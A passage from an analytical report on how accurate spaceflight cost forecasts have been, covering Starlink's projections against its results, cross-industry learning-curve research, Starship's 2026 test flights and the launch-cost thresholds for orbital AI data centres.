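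| Satellite internet profit, 2025 | $15 billion | $4.4 billion | 3.4 |
| Launch revenue, 2025 | $5 billion | $4.1 billion | 1.2 |

The profit result is operating income. The revenue result covers SpaceX's whole connectivity business, including services for governments, companies and mobile phones, which helps explain why revenue fell short by less than subscriber numbers did. The projection implied about $750 of revenue per subscriber, while the result was about $1,280, based on the number of subscribers at the end of the year. Average revenue per subscriber fell from $99 a month in 2023 to $66 a month in early 2026, or about $790 a year, so household customers alone may pay close to what SpaceX expected.

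Much of the error was in timing. Connectivity revenue in 2025 was close to SpaceX's projection for 2022. In the documents, SpaceX also expected satellite revenue to pass launch revenue by 2020, the year Starlink opened to customers. It had done so by 2024 at the latest. Subscriber numbers are further behind. In March 2026, Starlink had only half the users that SpaceX had projected for 2022.

Musk was also too optimistic about the number of launches. In October 2017 he told staff that SpaceX might launch as many as 52 rockets in 2019, but it launched 13, according to Wccftech's *Starlink Was At Heart Of SpaceX’s $30 Billion Goal*. By 2023 the company was launching at almost twice the rate it had hoped to reach in 2019.

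The forecast of the network's cost is harder to judge. Fortune (2017) reported Musk's estimate that the network would cost $10 billion and take more than five years to complete, and noted that some outsiders expected twice the cost. SpaceX spent $4.2 billion on capital equipment for its connectivity business in 2025 alone. But it had about 9,600 satellites in orbit by March 2026, far more than the 1,600 it had planned to launch in the first six years, so a higher total does not mean each satellite cost more than expected.

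SpaceX could survive forecasting errors that would have bankrupted Iridium, because it added satellites in batches as demand grew and could keep raising money in the meantime. Iridium had to finish almost its entire constellation before it could sell a worldwide service. SpaceX's error was also smaller. It fell short of its subscriber forecast for 2025 by a factor of 4.5, whereas Iridium fell short of a typical business plan by a factor of around 100.

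### Analysts who doubted SpaceX or underrated it

Some outsiders doubted the Starlink projections from the start. TalkSatellite's *Not So Fast SpaceX!* called the $30 billion forecast shocking and pointed out that a company's public statements are part of its strategy. Starlink's revenue reached only a third of the projection, so the doubts about the amount were justified. But the business was still very profitable, so it would have been wrong to conclude that it would fail.

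Analysts' estimates have also been too low. PitchBook (2026) estimated Starlink's 2025 revenue at $10.6 billion, 7% below the $11.4 billion SpaceX later reported for connectivity. Its estimate of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation was $5.8 billion, 19% below SpaceX's adjusted figure of $7.2 billion. These errors are small, but PitchBook was estimating a year that had already ended, and its estimates covered a slightly narrower business than SpaceX's figures did. The FAA's 2015 forecast was a much larger underestimate. It left out a constellation SpaceX had already announced, which suggests that the failures of the 1990s had made forecasters wary of such plans.

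### How incentives differ

Founders need to attract money and staff, and modest projections don't help them do that. Their forecasts often describe what would happen if the product worked on schedule and customers came as hoped. Such forecasts aren't necessarily dishonest. Musk's forecast of 52 launches was for SpaceX employees, so it may have been a target or a sincere belief rather than a sales pitch.

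Banks earn fees when companies sell shares, and SpaceX's 2026 prospectus lists Citigroup among the banks selling the company's stock. A bank hoping for business from space companies has little reason to publish a gloomy forecast, though this doesn't prove that Citigroup's 2022 forecast was biased. A forecast for 2040 also carries little risk for the analysts who make it, because they may have changed jobs before anyone can check it.

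ULA was selling expendable rockets when its chief executive questioned the savings from reuse, and Jurvetson had invested in SpaceX before he predicted that many smaller companies would collapse. Both had relevant expertise, but they also stood to gain if investors or customers believed them.

The law requires the FAA to promote commercial launches as well as regulate them, and its forecasts relied on information that companies supplied voluntarily. Boll, Sloan and Solem identified both the duty to promote launches and the reliance on company information as plausible sources of optimism, but could not measure the effect of either. By contrast, GAO and the White House budget office, which doubted the Shuttle's flight schedule, were responsible for questioning spending and gained nothing from a larger launch industry.

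## How cost forecasts have performed across many technologies

Much of the evidence on spaceflight forecasts comes from NASA and SpaceX, so it contains few independent cases. Other industries provide many more. Researchers have tested forecasting methods on dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and these tests show how large the errors usually are and whether the forecasts tend to be too pessimistic.

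### Wright's law and its rivals

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of annual costs and production volumes for each of 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. They tested six forecasting formulas by using earlier data to predict later costs that were already known, starting from many different years in each record.

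| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright's law with a one-year lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | About as good |
| Moore's law (general form) | Time, with a constant percentage fall each year | Slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse a few years ahead |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse far ahead |
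| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Large, erratic errors |

The first five formulas had similar errors. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The Nordhaus formula fit past costs well but predicted later ones badly, so a close fit to past data is not enough reason to trust a forecast.

The hindcasts also made Wright's law look easier to use than it is, because they used actual production in later years, which can be very hard to predict. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) expect solar panels to supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, with 90% probability. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. If cumulative production varied as much, then at a learning rate of 20%, uncertainty about production alone would change the forecast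 cost by a factor of 2.4.

Wright's law and Moore's law performed similarly because production usually grew at a steady rate, as it did with launch. If a product's cost falls by 10% a year while its cumulative production grows by 35% a year, cumulative production doubles every 2.3 years and cost falls by about 22% with each doubling. An analyst would find a learning rate of 22% even if production had no effect on cost. Sahal pointed out this overlap between the two laws in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed that it describes most of their data.

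The database had too few cases of production suddenly speeding up or slowing down to show which rule is right. Investors need to know this when they pay for a factory in the hope that higher volume will lower costs.

As with launch, lower costs can also raise volume, and so can government support. Wei, Smith and Sohn estimated learning rates for eight technologies, including efficient lighting, that had all been the subject of federal and state deployment programmes. Goddard's formula predicted costs nearly as well as Wright's, which suggests that some of the savings came from large annual output rather than accumulated experience. A factory with constant output would not get further savings of that kind.

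### How fast forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They started with 66 technologies, kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, and modelled each as a random walk with a trend:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials raises the cost by 10% this year, the forecast trend continues from the higher level.

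To forecast cost t years ahead, an analyst estimates μ from the past m yearly changes and extends it. New shocks then accumulate, each adding K² to the variance of the error, for a total of K²·t. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so after t years it adds K²·t²/m. Together:

error variance ≈ K² · (t + t²/m)

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For a forecast 15 years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (15 + 225/33), or 0.49, and the standard deviation is 0.70. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. Because y is a logarithm, the cost range runs from the median forecast divided by about 3.9 to the median multiplied by about 3.9.

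The table applies these values to a product that costs $100 today.

| Years ahead | Median forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $61 | $30 to $123 | $24 to $153 |
| 10 | $37 | $13 to $106 | $9 to $153 |
| 15 | $22 | $6 to $88 | $3.50 to $143 |

The ranges in the last column are wider because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data, and the average squared error was about twice what it would be if each year's shock were independent. When they allowed for correlation between one year and the next, the predicted size of the errors matched the actual size. So even for a product whose cost has been falling by about 10% a year for three decades, a 15-year forecast cannot quite rule out an increase.

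The same hindcasts provide the broadest available test for bias. Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias towards optimism or pessimism in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, costs fell slightly less than the trends predicted, so the forecasts were a little too optimistic, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test this. If simple extrapolation were generally too pessimistic, these tests should have shown it.

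The model can also forecast launch costs. According to Terzi and Nicoli's figures, the average cost per kilogram fell from $9,338 in 2015 to $3,868 in 2025, which gives a μ of −0.088. Technologies that improved at this rate typically had a K of about 0.09. If the model includes correlated shocks and allows for having only ten yearly changes, its median forecast for 2040 is about $1,000 per kilogram, with a 95% range of roughly $200 to $5,200.

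Proportionally, the published projection of $273 is as far below that median as the 2025 cost is above it. This calculation gives about a 5% chance that cost falls to $273 or lower, and about a 5% chance that it does not fall at all. The estimate is rough because it uses K from other technologies, leaves out Starship and extrapolates from a decade that may have been unusually good.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) forecast the costs of solar and wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water) in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They used methods of this kind, which had passed hindcasts on more than 50 technologies, and argued that most energy models had overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. *Clean technology cost projections* reported in 2025 that many projections for solar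 panels and batteries were still too pessimistic, which supports their criticism of other models but does not test their own forecasts. A few years of results would be a weak test of those forecasts, because with the solar values above, the 95% range after four years still runs from less than half the median to more than twice the median.

Farmer and Lafond's own solar forecast has been tested over a longer period. It started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013, and its trend implies about $0.30 ten years later, or roughly $0.39 in 2023 dollars. The actual price in Terzi and Nicoli's data was $0.31, which gives a score of about 1.3. The forecast was somewhat too pessimistic but well within its range. It is a real forecast rather than a hindcast, but it covers only a single, famously successful technology.

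### Experts compared with models

The argument that sceptics of cheap hardware have usually been wrong is about people's judgement, not formulas. Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon (2021) compared judgement with formulas in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took forecasts from structured surveys of energy experts, produced others with four models based on Wright's or Moore's law, and checked both sets against costs in 2019, at most ten years later. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser.

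The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, and the models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often. In a separate set of forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which fits a common finding that people are too sure of their estimates.

Both methods were too pessimistic. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes Verdolini as saying that median forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and the technologies were independent, there would be an 11% chance of at least five overestimates. But the same climate policies and markets affected most of the technologies during that decade, so they amount to fewer than six separate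 cases. Meng and colleagues also warn that the faster progress may not continue.

Wind power gives an idea of how large forecasting errors can be. In a 2020 survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts expected wind energy in 2050 to cost about half what experts had predicted in 2015. These are both forecasts, though, and we won't know until 2050 which was closer.

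Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three, for a score of around 0.33. An investor who halved these forecasts because solar forecasts had been too high would have made them too low by a factor of about six.

### Missing failures and changing trends

Selection bias affects these tests too, because Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which cancelled projects do not provide.

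Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, crude oil and sugar. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they used the complete records to identify them. A forecaster partway through a record would not have known whether an early fall in cost would last. Their finding that the hindcasts were unbiased therefore applies to technologies that did keep improving. Including the others might have revealed more forecasts that were too optimistic.

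The remaining 53 technologies are also an odd group to compare with rockets. Thirty-nine of them are chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, before the oil crises. The group includes cars but no aircraft, ships or rockets.

Trends can also change. Terzi and Nicoli cite *Variability of technology learning rates* (Carlino and colleagues, 2025) as showing that the rates vary. Terzi and Nicoli's own tests found that solar power began to improve faster in 2006, as launch did in 2010. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of building coal plants fell for decades and then started to rise around 1980. Few researchers had tested learning-curve forecasts before 2013, though Alberth's *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (2008) was an exception.

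Farmer and Lafond reply that their hindcasts include such breaks. The breaks made the errors larger, but they were not big or common enough to make forecasting useless. This argument supports their forecast ranges well, but gives much weaker support to a single figure for 2040.

### Which products become steadily cheaper

Builders assemble each nuclear plant on its own site over many years, while factories mass-produce identical solar panels. In *Modeling Technology Learning for Electricity Supply Technologies*, Azevedo, Jaramillo and colleagues found that all the studies they reviewed reported lower costs as capacity grew, except some studies of nuclear power. Meng and colleagues' models also gave lower 2030 cost forecasts for technologies made of many repeated modules. Making a plant safer can also raise its cost, and a simple cost per unit includes that increase without accounting for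 the added safety.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) offers a theory of why simple designs improve faster. Engineers try changes to a component and keep those that lower the total cost of that component and the parts that depend on it. Many changes succeed if no other parts depend on the component, but if ten do, a cheaper version often makes one of them more expensive. In a rocket, for example, a cheaper but heavier upper stage leaves less capacity for payload.

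These features can also improve forecasts for new products that have no cost history. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts are poor at predicting the cost of new technologies but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer. Sievert and colleagues (2024) matched such ratings to the learning rates of similar products. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

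Spaceflight hardware varies a great deal by these standards. The table gives rough numbers for early 2026. It uses the number of Starlink subscribers to estimate the number of terminals, and the number of satellites in orbit as a minimum for the number built.

| Hardware | Number made | Doublings since the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink terminals | Over 10 million | 23 |
| Starlink satellites | Over 9,600 | 13 |
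| Falcon upper stages | About 650 | 9 |
| Falcon boosters | About 110 | 7 |
| A typical NASA science satellite | 1 | 0 |

Starlink terminals are most like the products whose costs have fallen steadily. They are small and standardised, and SpaceX can put an improved version into production within months. Their cost has fallen rapidly, as research on other industries would suggest. Starlink satellites come next, since SpaceX builds them in series to its own design. A one-off science satellite has almost none of these advantages.

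Rockets are harder to classify. They are large and complex, and a mistake in a new version can destroy the payload. Reuse also means that factory workers build fewer boosters, so they gain experience more slowly even as the rocket begins to fly more often. Launch-site crews get more practice instead, because they recover, inspect and refly boosters many times a year. Their work has a short cycle and could keep getting cheaper, but this would not reduce the cost of building Falcon 9's upper stages.

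A larger rocket can also lower the cost per kilogram without any learning. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects* distinguishes between savings from repetition and savings from size in power plants, and includes a "knowledge gap" effect that limits how far designers can scale up. A forecast that applies only a learning rate to a much bigger rocket combines the two kinds of savings.

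Forecasters also have to assume how much experience carries over from older designs. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, found that this assumption can change a forecast substantially even when the learning rate stays the same. Suppose a new rocket has launched 1,000 tonnes, the whole industry has launched 40,000, and the learning rate is 20%. Over the rocket's next 1,000 tonnes, its cost falls by 20% if only its own experience counts, but by less than 1% if all rockets share one learning curve.

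## Present forecasts for Starship and data centres in orbit

Forecasts of very cheap launch now depend mostly on SpaceX's Starship, and the optimistic ones assume that nearly all of the company's experience with Falcon 9 will carry over to it.

### Starship in December 2026

SpaceX first launched Starship in 2023 and had made 15 test flights by mid-November 2026. Flight 12, in May 2026, was the first to use the current version, V3. Starship released working Starlink V3 satellites for the first time on Flight 13, on 24 July, although the flight was suborbital, as Boyle reported in *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact* (2026).

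Starship first reached orbit on 28 September, on Flight 14, and released 26 V3 satellites there, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and SpaceX cut the flight short. The flight lasted nearly two orbits, according to Boyle's *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (2026). SpaceX therefore met its June forecast of a first payload in orbit by the end of the year.

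On Flight 15, on 13 November, Starship released another 26 satellites. SpaceX had planned to catch both stages with the launch tower's mechanical arms, but it called off the booster catch over safety concerns (Boyle, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, 2026), and the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico. The tower caught the upper stage 22.5 hours later, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*. SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights, but not on Flights 13 to 15. No upper stage has flown twice, so full reuse is still unproven.

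SpaceX designed Starship V3 to carry 100 tonnes and expects a launch to deploy up to 60 V3 satellites. If 60 satellites weigh 100 tonnes, 26 weigh about 43 tonnes. That is nearly twice what a Falcon 9 can lift, but less than half of Starship's design payload. SpaceX may have chosen to carry lighter loads during tests.

The gap between Starship flights shrank from 66 days before Flight 14 to 46 days before Flight 15. It will be 33 days if Flight 16 launches on 16 December, the earliest date given by 林 (2026), in *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*. At that rate, Starship would fly 11 times a year.

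SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship by May 2026, including $1.84 billion in 2024 and about $3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). It spent $930 million in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the total will be roughly $18 billion by the end of the year.

SpaceX has missed most of its earlier target dates. The Next Web reports that the company flew Starship five times in 2025 against a target of 25. Falcon Heavy was five years late, the crewed Dragon capsule three years, and Starship's first attempt to reach orbit 21 months. SpaceX has also missed every date it set for reaching Mars. According to a tracker cited in the same article, SpaceX usually delivers new hardware two to five years late, but comes within about 10% of its targets once a vehicle is in regular service.

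### What a 99% cut would mean

SpaceX aims for Starship to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% "relative to the historical average launch cost". The average in its prospectus is Jones's figure of $18,500 per kilogram, so the target is $185 per kilogram or less.

The target of $185 per kilogram is 94% below Falcon 9's 2026 list price of about $3,250 per kilogram at full payload. That is a cut by a factor of 18, compared with a factor of 100 from the old average. Without the Shuttle and several small rockets, the old average is about $13,900, and a 99% cut would mean $139.

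To reach $185 per kilogram, a Starship carrying 100 tonnes must cost no more than $18.5 million per flight. Outside estimates of Falcon 9's marginal cost range from $13.7 million to $28 million, so SpaceX would have to fly a much larger rocket for about the same money. If a Starship costs $90 million to build, as The Next Web reports, construction alone costs $18 million per flight when spread over five flights. Over ten flights, it costs $9 million per flight, which leaves $9.5 million for everything else. SpaceX could therefore reach its 99% aim without the 100 flights per vehicle assumed in its lower target of $10 to $100 per kilogram, provided that refurbishment and ground operations are cheap.

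### Why computing in orbit needs cheap launch

The main attraction of computing in orbit is solar power. A satellite that follows the boundary between day and night is almost always in sunlight. SpaceX estimates that solar panels in space generate more than five times as much energy per unit area as panels on the ground. Operators would also avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can take years.

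In return, they have to launch everything that produces or uses the power. Besides the chips and solar panels, each satellite needs large radiators, because there is no air to carry heat away. The launch cost of supplying one kilowatt for a year is

L · m / T

where L is the launch cost per kilogram, m is the satellite's mass per kilowatt and T is its working life in years. A satellite that weighs 20 kg per kilowatt and lasts five years costs $13,000 per kilowatt-year to launch at $3,250 per kilogram, and $800 at $200 per kilogram. Electricity on the ground at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $876 per kilowatt-year.

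*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives an optimistic version of this calculation for a whole data centre. It assumes that a one-gigawatt system weighs 10,000 tonnes, a figure based on a claim by Elon Musk, and that launch costs $200 per kilogram. Launching the system would then cost $2 billion, which is modest compared with the cost of a data centre on the ground. At Falcon 9's list price, the launch would cost $32.5 billion.

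### Google's learning curve

The figure of $200 per kilogram appears in many of these discussions. The most detailed argument for it is in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, which Google researchers published in November 2025 to support a plan for satellites carrying Google's AI chips.

The first step was to estimate a learning rate from SpaceX's prices. Adjusted for inflation, these fell from at least $30,000 per kilogram for Falcon 1 to about $1,800 for Falcon Heavy, by which time SpaceX had launched roughly 400 tonnes. Prices therefore fell by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. Other reasonable choices of data gave 18 to 24%.

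They then extended the curve from $1,800 to $200, a ninefold fall. If the price falls 20% each time cumulative mass doubles, this takes 9.8 doublings, or about 920 times the starting mass. Starting from 400 tonnes, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes. That is about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year for ten years. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tonnes, the price would fall to about $300.

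The learning rate is calculated correctly but has a weak basis. Ten of the doublings used to calculate it occurred as SpaceX's total launched mass grew from 400 kg to 400 tonnes, when a single launch could double the total. The price also fell in jumps, as SpaceX replaced Falcon 1 with Falcon 9 and then introduced Falcon Heavy. The curve therefore mostly reflects new designs rather than practice with one rocket.

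The flight rate is demanding too. An average of 180 flights a year, each carrying 200 tonnes, would put 36,000 tonnes into orbit annually, more than Terzi and Nicoli project for the whole world in 2040. That payload is planned for a future Starship. With V3's 100 tonnes, SpaceX would need 360 flights a year to launch the same mass. According to The Next Web, American regulators have authorised up to 69 Starship launches a year, 25 in Texas and 44 from a pad in Florida.

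### Starting the curve from today

The forecast depends even more on the starting point than on the flight rate. Google's researchers started from Falcon Heavy's introduction in 2018, when SpaceX had launched a total of 400 tonnes. By the end of March 2026 the total was about 7,400 tonnes, which is 4.2 doublings later.

If the price had kept falling by 20% with each of those doublings, it would have been about $700 per kilogram by March 2026. Falcon Heavy's highest list prices in 2026 work out to at least $2,350 per kilogram at full payload, and Falcon 9's list price to $3,250. The curve's prediction was 20% to 30% of the actual price, so it was much too optimistic.

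It fits SpaceX's costs better. If landing the booster reduces Falcon 9's payload by 30%, outside estimates put the rocket's marginal cost between $860 and $1,750 per kilogram, or 1.2 to 2.5 times the predicted $700. SpaceX may have achieved part of the cost reduction that the curve predicts without passing the savings on to customers.

The table shows how much more mass SpaceX would have to launch to reach $200 at the same 20% learning rate. The last row uses a round figure from the lower part of the range for marginal cost.

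| Starting point | Dollars per kilogram | Mass launched so far | Further mass needed | Flights of 200 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy's introduction (Google) | $1,800 | 400 tonnes | 370,000 tonnes | 1,800 |
| March 2026, same price | $1,800 | 7,400 tonnes | 6.8 million tonnes | 34,000 |
| March 2026, Falcon 9 list price | $3,250 | 7,400 tonnes | 43 million tonnes | 210,000 |
| March 2026, Falcon 9 marginal cost | $1,000 | 7,400 tonnes | 1.1 million tonnes | 5,500 |

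Even in the last case, SpaceX would need about 560 flights a year until the end of 2035, three times Google's figure. With the 370,000 tonnes that Google assumed, there would be 5.7 doublings instead of 9.8. A price of $1,800 would then fall to about $510, and Falcon 9's list price to about $920.

Google's researchers acknowledge that the result is highly sensitive to the starting point. Falcon Heavy's original list price was about $1,400 per kilogram, unadjusted for inflation. Starting from that price instead of $1,800 would require 8.7 doublings and more than halve the mass needed, to about 170,000 tonnes. They chose the introduction of a new rocket as the starting point because they thought its price then was likely to reflect the underlying economics. They say they were judging what those economics could support, not predicting the price.

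That is a fair defence of $200 as a possibility, but it leaves the figure with little support from the learning curve. Starship could bring another sudden drop in price, as Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy did. The size of the drop would depend on Starship's design and on what SpaceX chose to charge, and cumulative tonnage would be a poor predictor of either.

The starting point also affects where the demand could come from. Google's researchers expect orbital computing to supply some of the launches that bring the price down. From their starting point, the price reaches $300 per kilogram after 104,000 tonnes, so most of the 370,000 tonnes would fly for less than that. If the curve starts from $1,800 in March 2026, customers would first have to launch about 1.9 million tonnes at more than $300 per kilogram, and few data-centre operators would want to pay that much.

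### Google's estimate from Starship's parts

In a separate estimate in the same paper, Google's researchers added up the costs of a planned future version of Starship instead of using the learning curve. They included its engines, structure and propellant, and used estimates for Falcon 9 to put refurbishment at about 1% of the vehicle's cost per flight.

| Flights per vehicle | Estimated launch cost per kilogram |
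|---|---|
| 1 | $460 |
| 10 | $60 or less |
| 100 | $15 or less |

If SpaceX kept a margin of 75%, the highest estimate found for its current launches, customers would pay less than $250 per kilogram at ten flights per vehicle. If refurbishment cost 15% of the vehicle's cost instead of 1%, the $15 figure would rise to $38. Propellant sets a floor of about $8 per kilogram.

This argument is better than the one from the learning curve because it describes the rocket that would make the flights. But it seems to leave out most fixed costs. With a 200-tonne payload, $460 per kilogram is $92 million per flight. A $90 million vehicle and $1.6 million of propellant account for almost all of that, leaving little for launch crews, launch sites or engineering staff.

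Those costs made the Shuttle so expensive. If Starship's staff and facilities cost $1 billion a year, they would add $28 per kilogram at 180 flights a year of 200 tonnes each, and the forecast would still hold. At 20 flights a year, they would add $250 per kilogram, four times Google's estimate for a vehicle that flies ten times. The estimate therefore depends as much on frequent flights as on reuse.

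### How much each kilowatt weighs

Google's researchers also compared the cost of launching solar-powered satellites with the cost of electricity on the ground. They used the Starlink V2 Mini, which weighs 575 kg and has solar panels that they estimated could produce 28 kW. If the satellite lasts five years and launch costs $200 per kilogram, the launch cost is about $810 per kilowatt-year. American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt-year for electricity. At $3,600 per kilogram, which the researchers took as the current price, the launch cost is $14,700 per kilowatt-year.

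This comparison favours space in two ways. It counts the cost of launching the satellite but not of making it, whereas an electricity bill also covers the cost of the power station. It also uses the V2 Mini, which carries internet equipment rather than racks of AI chips and the radiators to cool them. The paper's figures for older satellites are much higher. At the same launch price, they are $1,470 for the first Starlink satellites and $7,500 for those of the rival network OneWeb.

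SpaceX expects its AI satellites to be much lighter for their power. Its prospectus describes more than 100 kW of computing per tonne, or less than 10 kg per kilowatt. Starlink V3 may already be partway to that ratio. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts its solar power at about 100 kW. At 1.7 tonnes per satellite, that would be 17 kg per kilowatt, without AI chips.

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates a much higher mass per kilowatt in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), based on the size of each part of a one-megawatt system. The system needs 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. Together with batteries, these weigh 29.4 kg per kilowatt, about three times SpaceX's figure for the whole satellite. The structure, communications and other equipment bring the total to between 34 and 59 kg per kilowatt.

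Turyshev then asked how cheap such satellites would have to be. To compete with a data centre on the ground, they must satisfy

(L + B) · m + communications + operations ≤ cost on the ground

Here B is the cost per kilogram of building the satellite, and every term is a cost per kilowatt. Turyshev put infrastructure on the ground at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction together can then cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, even if communications and operations are free. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit.

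If launch fell to $200 per kilogram, the manufacturer would have $50 to $800 left to build each kilogram of satellite. Mass per kilowatt is therefore the most important assumption in Turyshev's calculation. At SpaceX's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt, the allowance for launch and construction rises to between $1,000 and $4,000 per kilogram, and the satellites might compete even if launch cost well over $200 per kilogram. SpaceX has not yet flown an AI satellite that could show which mass figure is closer to reality.

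### Forethought's thresholds

Forethought, a research organisation, published a more favourable analysis in May 2026. It estimated that solar power in orbit would cost the same as continuous off-grid power on the ground once launch cost about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than any current source on the ground at about $50. It estimated that orbital data centres would start to compete at about $100. It assumed a present launch cost of about $1,500 per kilogram, less than half of Falcon 9's list price.

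Forethought's researchers wrote that the economic case rests almost entirely on Starship becoming as reusable as Falcon. SpaceX sets a stricter condition. According to ISS Tracker's *Starship underpins SpaceXs growth ambitions*, the company warns in its prospectus that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling".

The difference matters because Falcon 9 discards its upper stage on every flight. If a third of Starship's $90 million construction cost goes into the upper stage, discarding it would add $30 million per flight, or $300 per kilogram with a 100-tonne payload. That alone exceeds Forethought's threshold of $250. Falcon's record with boosters is good evidence that SpaceX can reuse Starship's booster. But an upper stage returns from orbit at much higher speed, and Falcon 9's record provides little evidence of how often one can fly or what it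 costs to repair.

Forethought also allowed for chips that fail in orbit, where no technician can replace them. To make up for these failures over five years, operators might need about 38% more solar panels, racks, cooling and other supporting hardware. The researchers found that cooling was manageable and might cost less than on the ground. They expected limited bandwidth between satellites to restrict early systems to running AI models rather than training them, which requires much more communication between chips.

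### Turyshev's later work on replacing chips

Turyshev's later papers reach a more pessimistic conclusion, mainly because of how often operators would replace their chips. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes new computing hardware every four years, with a range of three to five. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports that Turyshev's final paper in the series found orbital data centres would cost 19 to 29% more than those on the ground, even at a launch cost of $100 per kilogram. They would break even only where electricity costs about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the industrial price in states such as Texas.

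Keeping a one-gigawatt system up to date would take about 12,000 tonnes of new computer modules a year. A data centre on the ground also has to buy new chips, but it can have them delivered by road. At $100 per kilogram, launching the modules would cost $1.2 billion a year, or about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would account for most of the gap between the Texas price and 25 cents.

Much of the disagreement between these analyses is over how many kilograms operators must launch each year per kilowatt of power. The table assumes a five-year life for SpaceX's satellites and a launch cost of $200 per kilogram for all three.

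| Source of the estimate | Mass launched per kilowatt per year | Launch cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's design figure | 2 kg | 5 cents |
| Google, from Starlink V2 Mini (no AI chips) | 4 kg | 9 cents |
| Turyshev, replacement modules only | 12 kg | 27 cents |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest, so this uncertainty matters about as much as whether launch costs $100 or $600 per kilogram. Part of the uncertainty comes from the replacement schedule. Operators could keep old chips running for longer, as some do on the ground, but each satellite would then do less work than a newer one using the same power.

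Tomaswick reports that replacing only a satellite's computer modules, instead of the whole satellite, cuts the launched mass by 43% but the cost of each calculation by only 10%, because processors and memory are so expensive. If operators replace the processors but keep the old memory and networking, each calculation costs 15% more than if they replaced all the computing hardware, because the old parts slow the new processors down.

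Forethought and Turyshev compare future launch costs with today's electricity prices on the ground. If power on the ground gets cheaper, that comparison will have made space look better than it should. Google's researchers cite solar panels as a precedent for steady learning, but cheaper panels would also lower the cost of power on the ground. Shortages of grid connections could instead make power on the ground more expensive or slower to obtain, and some companies might pay extra to avoid the delay.

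### Which assumptions SpaceX has demonstrated

Starship has reached orbit, released satellites and returned an upper stage to the launch tower. A year earlier, sceptics could reasonably have doubted all three. The cost forecasts require much more:

| Assumption | What the forecasts need | Shown by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-stage reuse | At least 10 flights each | One caught, none flown twice |
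| Booster recovery | Routine | Three catches in 15 flights |
| Flight rate | 180 a year on average | Four flights from May to November |
| Payload | 100 to 200 tonnes | 26 satellites, perhaps 43 tonnes |
| Satellite mass | 10 kg per kilowatt, including AI chips | About 20 kg per kilowatt, without them |
| Chip life in orbit | Four to five years | Radiation tests on the ground |

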